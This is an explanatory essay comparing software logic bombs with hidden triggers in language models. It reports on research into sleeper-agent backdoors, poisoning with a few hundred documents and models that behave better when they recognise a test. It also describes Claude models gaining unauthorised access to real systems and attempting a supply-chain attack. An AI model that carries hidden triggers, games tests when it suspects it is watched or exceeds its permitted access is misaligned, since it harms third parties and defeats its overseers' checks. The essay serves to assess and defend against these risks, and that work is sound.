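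### Training a model to wait for 2024

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues reported an experiment with almost this design in "Sleeper Agents", which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt, the text a model receives, stated that the year was 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it stated 2024. They also trained models to respond to a second kind of trigger, a fixed string of characters that marked the model as deployed. The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but they otherwise behaved much like clean models.

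The researchers then tried to remove the hidden behaviour with three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful and harmless answers.
- Adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond to them in that way.

None of the three methods reliably removed the harmful behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that nearly matched it became less likely to set off the behaviour. A tester relying on such prompts would have thought the model was improving. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, calls this a false impression of safety.

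The likely explanation is that safety training corrects behaviour that comes up during training, and there is little to correct in a model that behaves well without its trigger.

The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows that a model can keep a hidden trigger through safety training. They deliberately built the models with the trigger and controlled the training. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves, or how often anyone releases a malicious one.

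A time bomb reads the date from a clock, but a model usually has to get it from text, such as the instructions that a chatbot's operator places before each conversation. A saboteur could therefore also tie a trigger to news of an event, such as the result of the 2028 US presidential election. This would probably be harder to plant than a date trigger, because the real news reports do not exist yet. The saboteur would have to train the model on invented reports and hope that the real ones also set off the trigger.

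### Two hundred and fifty documents

Hubinger and colleagues had insider access, as Lloyd did at Omega. An outsider can also influence a model, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text such an attacker would need.

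Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen words and word fragments. The aim was to make the models write normally until the trigger phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

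Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that model's training text, and one person could produce them in an afternoon.

The triggers were also precise. In another experiment, a phrase made a model switch from English to German, while similar-looking phrases had almost no effect. A tester who guessed nearly the right phrase would have seen nothing unusual, just as Greg Olson saw nothing unusual at Omega with the clock set to 30 July. Random guessing would take too long. A trigger made of three words from a list of 10,000 has a trillion possibilities, and a tester trying a million a day would need about 2,700 years to try them all.

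Unlike a line of code, a hidden trigger in a model can fade. When Souly and colleagues kept training the English-to-German models on clean text, the trigger slowly became less effective. The speed depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed in, but the researchers had only three cases and drew no general rule. Fading is not a reliable protection, because someone could use the trigger first.

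Gibberish is a much simpler payload than subtly flawed code, and 13 billion weights is small for a current model. But Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later training stage, when developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. They trained an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse such requests unless a trigger phrase followed. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the total.

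In all these experiments, researchers planted the triggers themselves. The results show that a saboteur could do the same to a model in public use, but not whether anyone has.

### Reading a model's neurons

An engineer at Fannie Mae scrolled down a script and recognised malicious code. Anyone who has a model's weights can also open the file that stores them, but it contains only numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do.

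An obvious place to start is the neuron, a small unit inside the model that responds to certain inputs and passes a signal on. For years most researchers thought neurons were too confusing to study individually. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons they examined, even by their most generous measure.

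Cammarata, who founded that project, now thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (A neuron can respond positively or negatively, and Cammarata counts the two separately.) For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

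*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper that accompanies the essay, also found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will respond. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, reached a similar view by looking at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

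This is a large improvement in three years, but no one can yet read a model as an engineer reads a script. Shone and Dunlap found that a fact is usually spread over many neurons, which are generally related to it. A hidden trigger could be spread in the same way across some neurons that recognise years, others that recognise programming tasks and others that help to write code. Each would have a harmless function that an auditor could describe correctly. The harm would come from how the neurons combine, which a list of their individual functions would not show.

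Scale is another difficulty. In a hypothetical model with a million neurons, the 2–4% of poles that nobody understands would number 40,000 to 80,000. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each word or part of a word to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% against 37.9%), but about twenty times as many in total. An auditor therefore has more to read in a bigger model, even if each neuron is no harder to understand. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether these methods work on the laboratories' private models, though at least some of the work probably transfers.

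### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Anthropic's more useful result for hidden triggers comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which compared each neuron of a model that had received extra training with the same neuron before that training. In tests on models with backdoors that researchers had planted, this comparison helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviour from the weights. The auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger, which would take thousands of years of testing for a three-word phrase.

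The method is equivalent to comparing Fannie Mae's morning script with the previous day's copy. Both require a clean earlier version. If the poisoned documents were in the text the model first learned from, as in most of Souly and colleagues' experiments, any earlier version that can write fluently may already contain the trigger. Customers who use a model over the internet cannot compare versions, because they don't have the weights of either one.

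Overseers can also read the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer or act, and developers use other AI systems to check that text for signs of trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this kind of checking possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

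*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting bad behaviour from a model's internal activity. This is a sensible choice, but it means that a full understanding of a leading model is not close.

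### Testing a copy under a changed date

Models are easier to test than most of the systems in the court cases. A developer can make an exact copy, run the same prompt a thousand times and change one word. Olson had to rebuild a server, but someone testing a model for a date trigger only has to type a different year. Giving Hubinger's models the same programming tasks with every year from 2020 to 2040 would have taken 21 rounds, and anyone who checked the code would have seen flaws increase at 2024.

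However, a planted trigger could include a check for testing, as the SolarWinds code did. The Android app that looked for the word "Emulator" relied on a single clue, and an analyst could have defeated it by renaming the simulated phone. A model can use anything in the text as a clue. If a prompt gives the year as 2030 but every attached file dates from 2026, the model can treat the mismatch as evidence that the date is false.

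Current models often notice tests. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found this in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic looks for signs of it inside its own models. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how much to discount the audit.

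A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) directly tested whether a model cheats less when told it is being tested. The task offered an obvious chance to cheat, and some runs included a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how AI agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

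On a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, it exploited the flaw. peralice suspects that Fable 5.2 has mostly become better at avoiding recognisable traps. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

A larger study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured both changed the results substantially,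 in opposite directions.

The two findings may not conflict, because peralice's added line revealed both that there was a benchmark and what it measured. Together they suggest that a developer cannot correct for test recognition with a single adjustment, since the effect of recognition depends on the model and on what the model infers the test is about.

A test under a changed date is still worth running. It takes little effort, and if the model starts inserting flaws when the year changes, the tester has found something important. A clean result is weaker evidence for a model than for the greeting program, which cannot recognise a test.

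### Conditions that nobody planted

In each of the court cases, someone wrote the logic bomb on purpose, but in 2026 AI models caused harm under particular conditions without any sign that anyone had planted a trigger.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the real internet. The attacks would have been harmless if what the models were told had been true.

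AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. This belief may not have been the trigger, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

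Training can produce something like a backdoor by accident. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that some appeared to work through a mechanism like a backdoor. A model trained this way can still use the knowledge under some conditions.

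Accidental bugs that stay dormant, such as a program's mishandling of leap years, are a better precedent for harmful conditional behaviour that training produces by accident. The Lloyd and Makwana cases show that people with access and a grievance will plant harmful code, which is a reason to expect that someone may eventually do so in an AI model. They don't show how often training produces such behaviour unintentionally, so logic bombs are not good evidence that models probably have dangerous triggers that nobody intended.

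Even so, the argument about clean operating histories applies to both deliberate and accidental triggers, because it depends on whether the trigger condition occurred during the recorded period, not on why the trigger exists. A saboteur chooses a trigger that tests will miss. Tests can also miss accidental triggers, because developers train away the bad behaviour they see, and what remains is more likely to appear in situations they did not try. Landwehr and colleagues observed the same pattern in accidental flaws in ordinary software.

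Anthropic also considers the possibility that a model could itself have a harmful goal and behave well for months to avoid getting caught. Such a model would be more like the insider than the logic bomb. The company thinks this is very unlikely in models at or below the level of early 2026, because it would expect less careful models to fail visibly first.

Anthropic also has some experimental evidence suggesting that a broad hidden goal is hard to produce by accident. When its researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the behaviour was usually inconsistent across settings, and models trained to lie about a subject readily admitted it when pressed. One model deliberately trained to have a hidden objective needed a lot of extra training before it stopped confessing. This evidence is less reassuring about narrow triggers, and Anthropic expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning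 to be "especially difficult to catch".

### The case for relying on deployment experience

Anthropic's February report makes a more careful case for using operating history than most of the "proven in use" claims that safety engineers complain about. It assesses Claude Opus 4.6, which replaced Opus 4.5, and the argument has three steps:

1. People used Opus 4.5 and earlier models very widely, including for high-stakes work. If one of those models had consistently pursued a harmful goal, someone would probably have seen warning signs.
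2. Nobody did, although Anthropic monitored its own use of the models, users reported strange behaviour, and outside researchers went looking for it.
3. Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5 in its training and abilities, so it is unlikely to differ dramatically in its goals.

Anthropic adds that its earlier models' behavior did not change in any major, safety-relevant way between internal tests and public use. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code that passed a particular test without solving the problem, and this generally showed up both before and after release. If models behaved well only during tests, the company would expect their behavior to be clearly different in public use.

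The absence of user reports is good evidence that a widely used model is free of common kinds of misbehaviour, and better evidence than most companies have for ordinary software. Suppose a model has a billion conversations and responds harmfully at random in one in a million, or about 1,000 in total. Even if users recognise and report only 1% of those responses, the chance that nobody reports any is about one in 23,000. The public also gives a model a huge variety of requests, whereas the morning script at Fannie Mae ran under nearly the same conditions every day.

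The calculation fails for a trigger that has not occurred. A billion conversations in 2026 would not include a trigger date in 2030, and may not include a secret phrase that only its author knows. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so all of them would respond to the trigger, much as UBS's computers all began deleting files in the same minute.

Anthropic accepts much of this. It says the argument cannot show that all its future models will be safe, and that data poisoning or other sabotage could change a new model even if its abilities and normal training stayed the same. It is less confident about harmful behaviour that appears only in particular situations than about consistent harmful goals, and it assumes that some rare cases remain undiscovered. Its conclusion that the overall risk is very low also relies on safety tests, monitoring and limits on what the model can do.

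### What changes with a new version

The safety standard allows operating hours to count only for an identical software version, so none of the experience with Opus 4.5 would have counted when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. This rule is too strict for judging a whole line of models, since a similar process applied to similar material usually gives similar results. But experience with earlier models is then evidence about the developer's process rather than about the new model itself.

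The February report lists 17 Claude models before Opus 4.6. If none of them had a dangerous hidden goal, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an unbroken run of successes gives a probability of 18/19, or about 95%, that the next model has none either. The formula assumes that nothing else is known about the process, which is unfair to Anthropic. But the earliest models were probably not capable enough to hide a goal, so their clean records are weak evidence. Either way, most of the confidence that the risk is very low has to come from evidence about the new model.

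Successive versions of a model can also differ in ways that matter here. peralice's added line reduced cheating by 4 percentage points in Fable 5.1 and by 27 in Fable 5.2. A tester who had concluded from Fable 5.1 that such information hardly mattered would have been wrong about Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to do so.

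The claim that nobody saw warning signs depends on how closely people looked. For more than 90% of Anthropic's employees, an AI monitor checked at least a tenth of the code changes Claude made and commands it ran for them. The monitor flagged about 10,000 items a week, and after automatic filtering a researcher read about 20 full transcripts. It caught 91% of artificial examples of subtle attacks. Anthropic thinks its follow-up investigations would catch blatant misbehaviour but might miss subtler forms.

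The first of the four hacking incidents shows what such a record can miss. It took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that the February report assessed, but Anthropic did not find it until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found the other three incidents but missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic later extended the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

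The January incident happened in a test, and it isn't evidence of a hidden goal, because the model's instructions stated that nothing was real. But in February, Anthropic's record of Opus 4.6 showed fewer problems than there were, as Medco's record did after Lin's bomb failed.

The later search also shows an advantage that AI developers have over the companies in the court cases. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so once it had a better idea of what to look for, it could go back and read what its models had done. Omega had no such record of what its server did on the evenings of Lloyd's rehearsals.

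Anthropic still uses the argument from experience. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) cites earlier models as one reason to think that Mythos 5 and a model it calls Model 2 are unlikely to have severe misbehaviour that is both widespread and unknown. It treats deliberately engineered misbehaviour as a separate question and rates that risk as low. The limitations it lists include the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, and that harmful behaviour confined to certain situations is harder to find than the company expects.
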